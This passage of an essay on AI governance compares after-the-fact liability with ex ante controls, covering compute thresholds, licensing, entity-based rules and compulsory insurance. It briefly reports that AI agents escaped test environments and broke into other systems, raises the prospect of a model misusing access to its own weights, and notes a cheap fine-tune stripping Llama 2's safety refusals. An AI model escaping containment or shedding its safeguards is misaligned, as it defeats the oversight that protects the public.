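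A disaster can also be bad enough to remove the people and institutions that liability needs. Human extinction would leave no one to bring a claim, and a group that used AI to seize a country would presumably not leave its courts independent. In the notation above, *a* falls to zero, so a fine equal to the harm divided by *a* is undefined. Fear for themselves would give the company's owners some reason to be careful, but a person who weighs only their own life against a large profit may accept a risk that the other eight billion people would refuse.

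Courts have long had a doctrine for harm that damages cannot repair. An American court will ordinarily issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, only if the plaintiff would otherwise suffer irreparable injury. The Supreme Court said in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) that a plaintiff seeking a permanent injunction must show such injury, and also that remedies such as money would be inadequate, that the balance of hardship favours an order, and that the order would not hurt the public interest. In a 1987 case about oil exploration off Alaska, the Court remarked that money can seldom make up for an environmental injury, which is often permanent. An injunction that stops a danger before it does any harm is in effect ex ante regulation requested by a private party.

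The doctrine of irreparable harm shows that lawyers accepted prevention for harm that cannot be compensated well before anyone worried about AI. The doctrine is much less useful against rare catastrophes, because it requires the harm to be likely. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups had won restrictions on the US Navy's use of sonar off California, arguing that the sonar would injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions that the Navy had challenged. It held that a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible, and it gave great weight to the Navy's view that the training was important for national security.

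A 0.45 percent yearly chance of disaster would probably fail that test, however bad the disaster. A judge can stop a company from demolishing a building next week, but weighing a small chance of an enormous loss against the benefits of a whole industry is a job for a legislature or an agency.

### What the leading developers could pay for

The judgment-proof argument depends on the harm exceeding the developer's assets, but the harm from some very large accidents would not exceed them. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010 killed 11 people and caused a spill that lasted nearly three months. The disaster has cost BP more than $65 billion in clean-up, fines and compensation. BP waived the Oil Pollution Act's $75 million cap on damages, but it survived after selling assets and suspending its dividend. The tobacco industry's 1998 settlement with 46 American states was larger,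 at $206 billion, but the companies had 25 years to pay it and could raise the price of cigarettes.

At the time of the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japanese law made the plant's operator, TEPCO, liable without limit and regardless of fault, but required it to hold only ¥120 billion of insurance or other security for the site. In December 2023 the government estimated the total cost of the accident at ¥23.4 trillion, then about $160 billion. TEPCO could not pay, so the state set up a fund to advance it the money and took a controlling stake in the company. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about ¥13 trillion in damages, which they could not have paid, and a higher court overturned the order in 2025.

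TEPCO faced unlimited strict liability, which is about as severe as liability law gets, and this did not prevent the Fukushima accident. But TEPCO also had a licence and a regulator. A parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the company, the government and the officials who were supposed to supervise TEPCO. Fukushima is evidence both that liability can fail when the operator can't pay and that prior permission can fail when the regulator is weak.

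Pandemics can cause far larger losses. The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2022 that COVID-19 would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024. In October 2020, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers had put the cost to the United States alone at about $16 trillion, roughly half of it lost output and the rest the value they placed on deaths and illness.

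Company valuations give a rough idea of how much the developers could pay. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and OpenAI at $852 billion in March, while the market value of Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, had passed $4 trillion in January. Anthropic's valuation had roughly doubled in five months, so either Anthropic or OpenAI may be worth much more by now. The comparison uses a round figure of $1 trillion.

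A company worth $1 trillion could in principle pay for Deepwater Horizon 15 times over, or for Fukushima six times. It could pay less than a tenth of the cost of COVID-19, and Alphabet, at $4 trillion, could pay less than a third. A $1 trillion company might or might not be able to pay for a long power failure. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's published a scenario in which a cyberattack cut power to 93 million people in the north-eastern United States, with losses to the American economy of $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

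These comparisons overstate what the companies could pay, because they rely on market value, which can fall sharply after a disaster. BP's shares lost about half their value in the ten weeks after the explosion, and TEPCO's lost more than 90 percent in three months. Much of an AI developer's value comes from the profits investors expect from future models, and they would expect far less if one of its models had just caused a disaster. The fall in value would not weaken deterrence much, since owners lose money through the share price as well as through court judgments, but it would leave much less for victims to collect.

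The premise that developers could not pay for the harm holds, then, for an engineered pandemic or a war, but not for every large accident. For large frontier AI developers, it supports early control only if the disasters in question are trillion-dollar ones. The threshold is much lower for small companies. A start-up worth $100 million that adapts an open-weight model could do far less damage than BP did and still be unable to pay for it.

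### What prevention is worth

Even where liability fails, a particular rule may cost more than the harm it prevents. A rule that cuts the yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss by 0.3 percentage points, about the gap between the firm's choice and the best outcome in the illustration, has an expected benefit of $30 billion a year. It is worth adopting only if it costs less than that. The extra safety spending in the illustration is well below that limit, at about $10 billion a year. But world output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a rule that kept output 0.025 percent lower would cancel the whole benefit.

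Small errors in the probability change the answer completely. If the rule cuts the chance by only 0.03 points, it is worth just $3 billion a year, and nobody can check which figure is right against records of past disasters of this kind. In response to such uncertainty, the international lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, rely on the precautionary principle, which they take to mean that governments should not postpone preventive measures for lack of full scientific certainty if delay may have irreversible consequences. They argue that this is already a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to act against the risk that AI could cause human extinction. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. Even if they are right about the law, a duty to act does not settle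 whether a government should spend $3 billion or $300 billion.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticised the stronger versions of the precautionary principle, which would restrict an activity until someone proves it safe. He argues that restrictions create risks of their own, so the principle, applied consistently, forbids both acting and failing to act. For example, a ban on a new drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves them exposed to the disease.

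In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein proposed a narrower Anti-Catastrophe Principle. It applies when some outcomes would be catastrophic and regulators don't know enough to assign probabilities to them, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Under the principle, regulators should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. Sunstein added that they should still consider what precautions cost, and that it makes no sense to avert one catastrophe by steps that risk another.

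The economist John Harsanyi pointed out that anyone who used maximin as a general guide to life could never cross a street, since the worst outcome of crossing is death. Sunstein avoids this problem by confining his principle to cases where probabilities are unavailable, but it is debatable whether AI is such a case. Many researchers give a probability of an AI catastrophe, though their numbers differ enormously. Someone who treats those numbers as rough estimates can still multiply them by the loss and see whether a rule is worth its cost over most of the range. Maximin is easier to justify for someone who thinks they are guesses with no content.

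The principle also gives a clear answer only when the options have clearly different worst outcomes. Suppose strict controls prevented the disaster their supporters fear but delayed a vaccine that AI would have designed in time to stop a natural pandemic. The worst outcome of regulating could then also be millions of deaths. Sunstein's principle supports measures with little downside, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, much more strongly than it supports a long halt in development.

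Kolt adapts this reasoning to "algorithmic black swans", rare and extreme harms from AI that are hard to predict. The term "black swan" comes from the writer Nassim Taleb. Kolt argues for acting early because prevention can be much cheaper than repair, it preserves choices that a disaster would close off, and some harms cannot be remedied later. Like Sunstein, Kolt rejects pursuing safety regardless of the downsides, because heavy restrictions could deprive society of large benefits and might even slow work on making AI safer. Some pandemic lockdowns, for instance, harmed people by making it harder to see a doctor.

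If the harms Kolt describes are really unpredictable, lawmakers can't write a rule aimed at any one of them. Kolt instead proposes collecting information from developers, rewarding people who find flaws, and using several kinds of regulation that are unlikely to fail together. This is sensible, though it is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience than to licensing. Kolt also counts gradual damage, such as AI-written text that deepens political polarisation, among the black swans, but the case for acting early is weaker for such slow harms.

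Kolt recommends that regulators keep cost-benefit analysis but give extra weight to the worst outcomes. This makes sense because a loss of $10 trillion would hurt a society more than ten thousand losses of $1 billion spread over many years. The society could not borrow or insure its way through the larger loss. The extra weight raises the amount worth spending but does not remove the limit. If regulators counted each dollar of catastrophic loss twice, the rule in the example would be worth up to $60 billion a year, and a version that cost $100 billion would still cost more than it was worth.

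## The case for controlling AI compute in advance

A preventive rule is easier to justify if it burdens few people and if officials can tell who is breaking it. In February 2024, Sastry and 18 colleagues from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several other institutions argued that governments can write such rules for AI by regulating computing power. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. A government can look for these chips to find out who is building such a model, or to stop them.

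Their argument for acting before harm takes up only two short paragraphs. It has four steps:

1. Controls on compute are often blunt, and they act far upstream of both the harms they might prevent and the benefits they might block.
2. Policymakers have often preferred to make people pay for harm after it occurs.
3. Some harms are so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards. Catastrophic risks and risks to national security are often of this kind.
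4. Governments could therefore reserve compute controls for risks that later payment would not adequately address.

The passage appears in a list of safeguards against the misuse of compute controls, so it is meant to limit them. It describes when such controls are acceptable, but not whether they work or whether another preventive rule would work better. A full case for controlling compute must also show that rules on the use of finished models would not be enough and that compute is the best place to intervene earlier. Sastry and colleagues argue for both claims elsewhere in the paper.

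The third step applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because the largest developers could pay for most industrial accidents on record. In national-security cases, the problem is often that a hostile government would ignore the penalty rather than be unable to pay it.

### The citation behind the second step

Sastry and colleagues cite "Galle (2013)" as evidence that policymakers prefer to charge for harm afterwards. Their reference list shows that they mean Galle's *Tax, Command -- or Nudge?*, not his later article on timing. The 2013 article compares taxes and commands with nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented. Its leading example is New York City's attempt to stop restaurants selling sugary drinks in cups larger than 16 ounces.

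Galle's article has little to do with timing, which he sets aside because other writers had covered it. He remarks that timing often makes no difference to people who plan ahead. He reports that most commentators, who are scholars rather than policymakers, strongly favour prices over commands, but he argues that nudges and some traditional commands can work better than taxes.

The citation therefore does not support the claim. Galle's 2015 article would have been a better choice because it at least describes a consensus in favour of acting late, though only to attack it. Logue, who also disputes that consensus, quotes Galle's summary of what scholars agree on: "That approach, in a word, is price."

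The mistake barely weakens the conclusion. If policymakers have no general preference for waiting, compute controls are easier to justify. We can also repair the second step by restating it as a preference for prices over commands, which the 2013 article does document. The argument would then be that some harms are too large for anyone to pay for, so the threat of liability will not prevent them and the state has to use commands. But this version overlooks a tax on compute, which is a price that a company pays before any disaster, when it still has the money.

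### Why rules on finished models may come too late

Sastry and colleagues expect any system for regulating frontier AI to include rules on deployment, meaning the use of finished models. They give two reasons why such rules would not be enough against the worst risks.

One reason to control compute in advance is that copies of a trained model are hard to find. A model consists of weights, the numbers it acquires during training, and anyone who has them can copy them. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but running a copy takes perhaps a few dozen. A developer may publish the weights, or a hacker or an employee may steal them. The thieves could be criminals or a foreign state, and both would be hard to monitor and have little fear of a fine.

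The other is that a model can do damage out of all proportion to its use. A regulator might try to watch only the largest deployments, or only sensitive ones such as those in power grids. But one person might use a model once to design a pathogen, and the design could then spread without the model. A model that pursued goals its developers did not intend could also do harm before release, from inside the company, where it might have access to private code and to its own weights. (In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and broken into other systems.)

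*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) had already made a similar case. It defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. It gives three reasons these models are hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may fail to notice them. Nobody knows how to reliably prevent people from misusing a model after release. And capable models can spread quickly, which lets people get around the original developer's safeguards.

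These arguments show that some rules have to apply before release, but not that those rules have to cover compute. The risk of theft is a reason to make companies guard their weights, and the risk of harm inside the company is a reason to test models before employees use them. A government could require both without tracking compute. It would need to track compute mainly to find out who is training such models, including developers who wouldn't report it voluntarily.

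### What makes compute easier to control

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with the other inputs to AI and with the finished model, using their own judgment to rate each on four properties.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
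| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is detectable because of its size. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres in the world could draw more than 100 megawatts in 2023.

Computing power is excludable, meaning its owner can keep other people from using it. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and two people cannot use the same computing power at once. But nobody can take back an algorithm after it is published. The American government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

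Compute is also much easier to measure than a laboratory's talent, since officials can count chips and look up their speeds. And the supply chain had very few suppliers when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Taiwan's TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build, and Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

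Controls on data-centre AI chips would leave nearly all other computing unaffected. Sastry and colleagues estimate that these chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

A government that finds a data centre would still need reports from the operator, or some way to inspect the work, to know what the chips inside are doing. A determined state might also hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though this would cost more.

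Sastry and colleagues think chips are a physical bottleneck for AI, comparable to the enriched uranium that bombs need, though Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck. Sastry and colleagues compare a data centre to an enrichment plant and consider the chip supply chain in some ways easier to control than the nuclear one. Each item covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking depend on a single supplier.

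But they concede that the comparison with uranium fails once training is over. Someone who learns how a bomb works still needs uranium to build one, but someone who obtains a model's weights doesn't need to train the model. Chips therefore limit who can train a frontier model much more than who can run a copy. This means the effectiveness of compute controls is limited by how well the companies that comply with them protect their weights.

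### What a government could do with it

Sastry and colleagues say that compute could help governments see who is building what, allocate resources between projects, and enforce rules. They sketch several measures for each purpose without endorsing them, and say they disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

To monitor large-scale AI development, a government could require cloud companies to identify customers who buy very large amounts of compute and to report the largest training runs. Most AI developers rent their chips, and cloud companies often bill by the hour for each chip, so the companies already have much of this information. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 included similar requirements, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

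Reporting would also help after harm occurs. If investigators can trace a harmful output to a particular model, the cloud company can shut the model down and help identify who was running it. A reporting duty therefore makes liability more effective, and a government could justify it without appealing to catastrophic risk.

A government or group of governments could control the allocation of AI chips by creating a compute reserve. The reserve would buy most or all of the newest chips at market prices and release them in stages. It might review the evidence on safety every six months. If AI seemed to be advancing too fast for society to adapt, the reserve could fill only half of each order and hold the rest for the next six months, renting out the held chips for graphics or low-risk projects. This would probably raise chip prices, and the held chips would lose value as better ones appeared.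 The reserve would also give a few officials power over the pace of AI development.

Regulators could enforce limits on AI training by having manufacturers restrict how chips communicate. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. A manufacturer could build chips that communicate at full speed within an approved group but only slowly with any chip outside it. The owner of one group could do plenty of ordinary work but would struggle to combine many groups to train a frontier model. The restriction would stay with the chip wherever it was sold, and it would prevent a forbidden training run instead of punishing it afterward. Sastry and colleagues called such hardware measures highly speculative because nobody had shown that they would withstand tampering or leave harmless work unaffected.

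The argument about harm that nobody can pay for matters most for measures like the reserve and the limits on networking, because both would delay or stop many harmless projects to prevent a few dangerous ones. A reporting duty doesn't stop any projects, so a much weaker argument is enough to support it.

### Licences for frontier models

Anderljung and colleagues propose a fuller system of regulation with three parts. A body with members from industry, government and outside groups would write safety standards. Developers would register with a regulator and report to it. The regulator would enforce the standards by penalising developers who broke them, or by requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model and perhaps also to develop one.

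The standards they suggest begin with testing a model for dangerous abilities and for whether people can control it. Outside experts would also examine the model. The results would determine how the developer could deploy it, from unrestricted release to no release, and the developer would repeat the assessment if new information appeared. For later models, they mention stricter rules, such as avoiding large jumps in ability from one generation to the next.

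Here, compute determines whom the rules cover. Nobody can tell in advance exactly which models will be dangerous, so the rules have to apply to models that *could* be. The paper suggests using a very large amount of training compute as an initial way to identify these models. It acknowledges that its definition isn't precise enough for a statute, and that good data and new algorithms can also produce a leading model.

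If a training plan does not reveal what the model will be able to do, a licence to deploy is easier to defend than a licence to train. An official approving the plan can judge little beyond the company's security and record, while one deciding on deployment can look at tests of the actual model. A licence to train makes sense mainly for dangers that arise before deployment, such as theft or an accident inside the company.

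### Whether training compute still tracks capability

A compute threshold uses the size of a training run as a proxy for danger. In early 2024 this was a reasonable approximation for general-purpose models. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, a 350-million-fold increase in 13 years, and that the added compute had reliably produced more capable models.

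They also cite scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used in training. In the best-known early version, published in 2020 by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, a language model's error in predicting the next word falls roughly in proportion to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is training compute. Ten times the compute therefore reduces the error by about 11 percent. But the formula describes average error and is of little use for predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software.

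The relationship has loosened since then, mainly because developers have found other ways to spend compute. Nearly all of it used to go into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and learns from successful attempts. They also let models reason at length before answering, which uses more compute on every question.

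OpenAI's releases show the effect. GPT-4.5, its largest model when it was released in February 2025, scored 37 percent on a well-known mathematics competition, while o3-mini, a cheaper model trained to reason, scored 87 percent. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.5 at most things, had probably taken less compute to train. Epoch attributed this to the high returns from extra reinforcement learning at the time, and expected OpenAI to go back to larger training runs.

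DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. The published sizes of its base model and training data imply about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, roughly a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that triggered reporting under Biden's executive order.

A model's performance also depends on how much compute it uses to answer. In December 2024 the organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent in one configuration and 88 percent in another that used 172 times as much compute. Both configurations used the same model, so the training compute was the same. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rules based on training compute will miss more of the danger if progress depends on compute used after training. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026,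 which Yoshua Bengio chaired, found that improvements were increasingly coming from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

One reply is to count the compute used after pretraining as well. Reinforcement learning also takes place in data centres, and it has become compute-intensive. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the company's chart showed about as much compute going into reinforcement learning as into pretraining. California's 2025 law on frontier models already counts later training towards its threshold.

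Compute used to answer queries is harder to include, because it depends on what customers do after release. Sastry and colleagues point out that companies already used most of their AI compute to run models rather than train them, and that serving millions of people takes large data centres. A regulator could therefore see the biggest deployments, but would have little chance of noticing one criminal running a stolen model for a week on a few dozen chips.

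Training compute still separates companies that could build a leading model from everyone else, but it has become a poor way to rank the leading models by danger. It is still useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look, which is how Anderljung and colleagues meant to use it. A law that treated every model above a compute threshold as dangerous and every model below it as safe would misclassify many models.

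### Dangerous models below the threshold

Even if compute tracked capability perfectly today, a fixed threshold would weaken over time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train now would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. Their plausible range for the halving time was roughly 5 to 14 months, so the compute needed could fall by a factor of about 6 to 150 over those three years.

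Chips get cheaper too. Sastry and colleagues say that renting enough compute for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost at least $100 million. That figure is far too low, because their footnote calculates the cost for GPT-4, which they put at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On the same assumptions, a 10²⁶ FLOP run would have cost about $520 million. If the compute needed to train a given model halves every eight months and chips give twice as much computing per dollar every two and a half years, training the same model would cost about $10 million after three years.

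They reply that compute controls matter most for the leading models of the day. Reaching a given level of ability gets cheaper over time, but developing the best model still takes an enormous amount of compute, so the newest dangers will appear first among a few large companies. They also suggest using the time that controls provide, together with the more powerful models still covered by them, to build defences such as better cybersecurity before the same abilities reach everyone.

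This reply works if defenders can keep ahead. In cybersecurity, a defender with the best model may find and fix a flaw before an attacker with last year's model can exploit it. The reply works less well for abilities that stay dangerous even when other people have better models. A model that can guide a novice through making a lethal virus will be just as dangerous in three years, unless someone has used the time to improve vaccines or restrict the materials. If restrictions delay the spread of AI by only months, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, compute controls are much less useful, since few governments can rebuild their biological defences in under a year.

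Copying from stronger models shortens the delay further. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues did this in *s1* (2025), using 1,000 questions and reasoning written out by one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model did better than OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. They started from an open-weight model that had already been trained extensively, so the seven chip-hours covered only the last step of training.

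Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, and training that model takes a great deal of compute, so controls on the leading developers can still affect when an ability first appears. These developers can also look for customers who are collecting answers in bulk and cut them off. But monitoring may not catch a customer who collects only a thousand answers, and people can run an open-weight model themselves without any company monitoring them.

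Some dangerous models need little compute. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. Anderljung and colleagues describe researchers who used a narrow drug-discovery system to search for poisons. It found more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons.

Biden's order dealt with this problem by setting the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at one-thousandth of the general one. A lower threshold helps only where officials already know which kind of data is dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow models from their proposal and say more targeted laws should cover them. Sastry and colleagues agree that compute controls could not reliably reach such models.

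Safety features can also be cheap to remove. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used $200 and a single chip to train a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 to answer most of the harmful requests it had been built to refuse. Meta had already invested in safety testing, and no compute threshold could sensibly cover such a small amount of training. A government that worries about such changes has to decide whether companies may publish their models' weights.

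### Privacy and power

People use computers for much of their work and private life, so any government monitoring of computing could threaten their privacy. Sastry and colleagues answer that their proposals concern only industrial quantities of compute. If cloud companies had to identify customers who rent hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, the government would learn nothing about an ordinary person's photographs or messages.

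That answer is good as long as the threshold stays high. Businesses also worry that a regulator collecting details of every large training run would learn a great deal about each company's plans and would be an obvious target for spies. A leak could spread the abilities that the rules were meant to contain. Sastry and colleagues suggest collecting as little as possible, and they hope for technology that could show whether a run complied with the rules without disclosing anything else.

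Concentration of power is a more serious objection. An agency that can deny chips to a developer could favour its friends or suppress its critics, and a future government might inherit that power and use it worse. Companies could also try to turn the rules against their competitors, and large companies can afford a licensing process more easily than small ones can. *Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors, several of whom worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though they wrote as individuals.

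Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on legal limits and oversight to contain it. Such limits work tolerably well for many agencies in countries with independent courts. They would be less effective for an international body that controlled the world's chip supply, because no comparable court would oversee it. The objection is therefore weak against reporting duties, stronger against licences, and strongest against a compute reserve or chips that officials could switch off remotely.

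Controls also encourage evasion. American restrictions on chip exports have already led to smuggling, and over time they give other countries a reason to build their own supply chains. If they succeeded, compute would lose its concentrated supply chain, one of the properties that make it easy to control.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, June 2025). They would regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, instead of individual models or particular uses. A law might apply, for example, to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

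One argument is that many of the risks come from how a company behaves rather than from the properties of a single model. A company decides how well to protect its model weights, what its employees may do with an unreleased model, and whether anyone can raise an alarm. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank as a whole without approving each loan.

This approach avoids several problems with compute thresholds. All of a company's research spending counts towards the same total, whether the compute goes into pretraining, reinforcement learning or long answers. A company could not escape the rules by keeping each training run just under a threshold, and the rules would also apply to models it never released. A university or start-up would stay exempt even if it trained one fairly large model.

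The exemption is a weakness too, because a small company that distils a leading model, or builds a narrow one for biology, might never spend close to $1 billion. Spending is also easier to disguise than a building full of chips, since a company can move costs to a subsidiary or dispute what counts as research. The state can examine only the companies it knows about, so it would still want reports from cloud providers and chipmakers to find the others.

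A company-based rule looks like the better choice for the few well-known developers. Most of what a regulator would want from them, such as secure weights and careful internal testing, has to continue across training runs. Compute is more useful for noticing new developers, and tests of each model are still necessary to decide what a company may release. A law could combine all three approaches, using spending or total compute to decide which companies it covers.

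### Safeguards on compute controls

Sastry and colleagues propose five limits on any government that uses compute to regulate AI:

- It should leave out small-scale computing and chips that have nothing to do with AI.
- It should protect privacy, by collecting little information and keeping it secure.
- It should use compute controls only for risks that justify acting before harm occurs.
- It should review the controlled technologies and thresholds at least once a year, since a rule can become too strict as well as too loose.
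- It should write legal protections into the controls, in the statute itself if possible. These include limits on what regulators may demand and whom they may regulate, public consultation on new rules, review by courts, protection for whistleblowers, and public reports.

The exemption for small-scale computing and the yearly review will eventually conflict. As training gets cheaper, smaller and smaller computers will be enough to produce dangerous abilities. If the regulator lowered the threshold each year to keep up, it would in time be supervising universities, start-ups and finally people at home. If it kept the exemption instead, it would have to stop regulating each dangerous ability once that ability needed little enough computing to be exempt.

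Sastry and colleagues would keep the exemption. They accept that many capabilities, including risky ones, will become achievable on what they call "ungovernable" compute, and that governments will then have to rely on other defences. Their proposal would therefore restrict each new generation of models only temporarily. Its value depends on how long the restriction lasts and whether anyone uses the time to prepare.

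## The case for liability and insurance that work before harm

A duty to pay for harm applies to models of any size, including dangerous models that need too little computing power for compute controls to work. This is one attraction of a middle position that keeps liability but tries to repair it, so that the potential cost of a disaster affects companies' decisions before it happens. Most supporters of this position also accept some safety rules.

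### Combining a standard with lawsuits

Economists had mostly treated safety rules and liability as alternatives. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, argued that using both often works better than using either alone. In the model, firms differ in how much harm they could do. Each firm knows its own potential harm, but the regulator knows only the distribution across firms, so it has to set one standard for all of them. Courts can measure the harm afterwards, but some victims never sue and some firms can't pay.

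Suppose eight factories each have a yearly accident risk of *p(x) = 0.1/(1 + x)*, where *x* is the factory's yearly safety spending in millions of dollars. An accident would do $40 million of harm at seven of them and $1 billion at the eighth. All eight could pay for the harm, but victims manage to sue after only one accident in four.

| Rule | Each small factory spends | The large factory spends | Total spending plus expected harm |
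|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard alone | $3 million | $3 million | $56 million a year |
| Liability alone | $0 | $4 million | $52 million a year |
| $1 million standard plus liability | $1 million | $4 million | $45 million a year |
| Best possible | $1 million | $9 million | $40 million a year |

A regulator acting alone would choose a standard of $3 million, which is too strict for the small factories and too lax for the large one. With liability in place, the regulator can lower the standard to $1 million, because the large factory will spend $4 million anyway. Shavell proves that whenever liability leads some firms to do more than the rules require, the best standard is lower than it would be without liability.

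If liability is too weak for that, adding it to a standard achieves nothing. Suppose the large factory had only $300 million in assets. The threat of a lawsuit would then lead it to spend just $1.7 million, so the regulator would do better to keep the $3 million standard, and no factory would exceed it. A developer that could cause a $10 trillion disaster may be in a similar position. Shavell's model therefore supports combining rules and liability for catastrophic risks only if someone can first make liability stronger.

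Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, doubts that liability and regulation need to be combined even in Shavell's example. If courts there multiplied damages by four to make up for the missing lawsuits, liability alone would bring the total down to $40 million, provided the large factory could pay $4 billion. Schmitz proves that when courts set damages correctly and all firms are equally rich, using both instruments never beats using the better one alone. Using both can help when wealth varies, because the safety standard controls the poor firms while liability controls the rich ones. For AI, which firms count as rich depends on the accident, since a trillion-dollar developer could pay for a large industrial accident but not for a pandemic.

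Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a different reason to combine liability with regulation. In their model, victims always sue and firms can always pay, but firms are liable only if they are negligent, and nobody knows in advance how much care a court will demand. Extra care then lowers a firm's expected cost of accidents and also makes a court less likely to find the firm negligent if one happens.

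The second benefit depends on how predictable the courts are. Suppose the best level of care costs $10 million. If courts might require any amount from $9 million to $11 million, with each equally likely, spending an extra $1 million on care lowers the firm's chance of losing in court by 50 percentage points, so the firm will tend to spend too much. If the range is zero to $20 million, the same extra spending lowers that chance by only 5 points, and the firm may well spend too little.

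A minimum standard makes the firm spend more on precautions, so it helps only when the firm would otherwise spend too little. Kolstad and colleagues (*American Economic Review*, 1990) find that this happens when courts are very unpredictable, further precautions are expensive, or the firm expects courts to be lenient. Rules and liability then complement each other, and the regulator should set the standard somewhat below the best level of care because liability will lead the firm to make up the difference. Schmitz notes that in this model a regulator could reach the best outcome with rules alone, so the model does not explain why a state should keep liability at all.

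Frontier AI probably fits the first situation. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) found little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models. But Kolstad and colleagues also suggested using rules alone where a lawsuit cannot succeed, which they thought might be true of new and possibly catastrophic harms.

### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

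The simplest fix is to exclude firms that couldn't pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, models a law that bars anyone whose assets fall below a set minimum from a dangerous activity. Such a law excludes some worthwhile activity, but in the model it is still worth having if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm when nobody takes care. The best minimum is always less than the full harm, because someone who could pay for nearly all of it already has nearly the right incentives.

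An asset requirement limits who may take part, but it doesn't make participants more careful. A $100 billion minimum would shut start-ups out of frontier AI development and leave a trillion-dollar developer as careful as before.

Compulsory insurance can raise both the expected cost of a risky activity and the savings from making it safer. Shavell imagines a person with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to lose $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium will be $5,000. Reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save the uninsured person $100. It would save the insured person $500, as long as the insurer notices and lowers the premium.

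Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $500 billion loss. Uninsured, it expects to lose $50 million a year. Full cover would cost $500 million a year plus the insurer's expenses and a margin for uncertainty. Halving the risk would save the developer at least $250 million a year if it were insured, compared with $25 million if it were not.

If the insurer can't observe how careful developers are, careful and careless ones will pay the same premium. Insurance then weakens a developer's incentive to take care, because the insurer bears losses that the developer would otherwise bear, and the premium leaves the developer with less money to lose. Shavell shows that compulsory insurance may then be worse than a minimum-asset rule.

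Insurance is unlikely to work without liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group whose draft report had suggested that insurance alone would make AI companies bear their costs.

It would also be difficult to find an insurer with $500 billion. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising the money from investors through catastrophe bonds. Their money would be held in safe assets while the developer paid them a yearly return, and they would lose it if a defined disaster occurred. A regulator could make a minimum amount of this cover a condition of a licence. The money would then be available to victims even if the developer's share price had collapsed.

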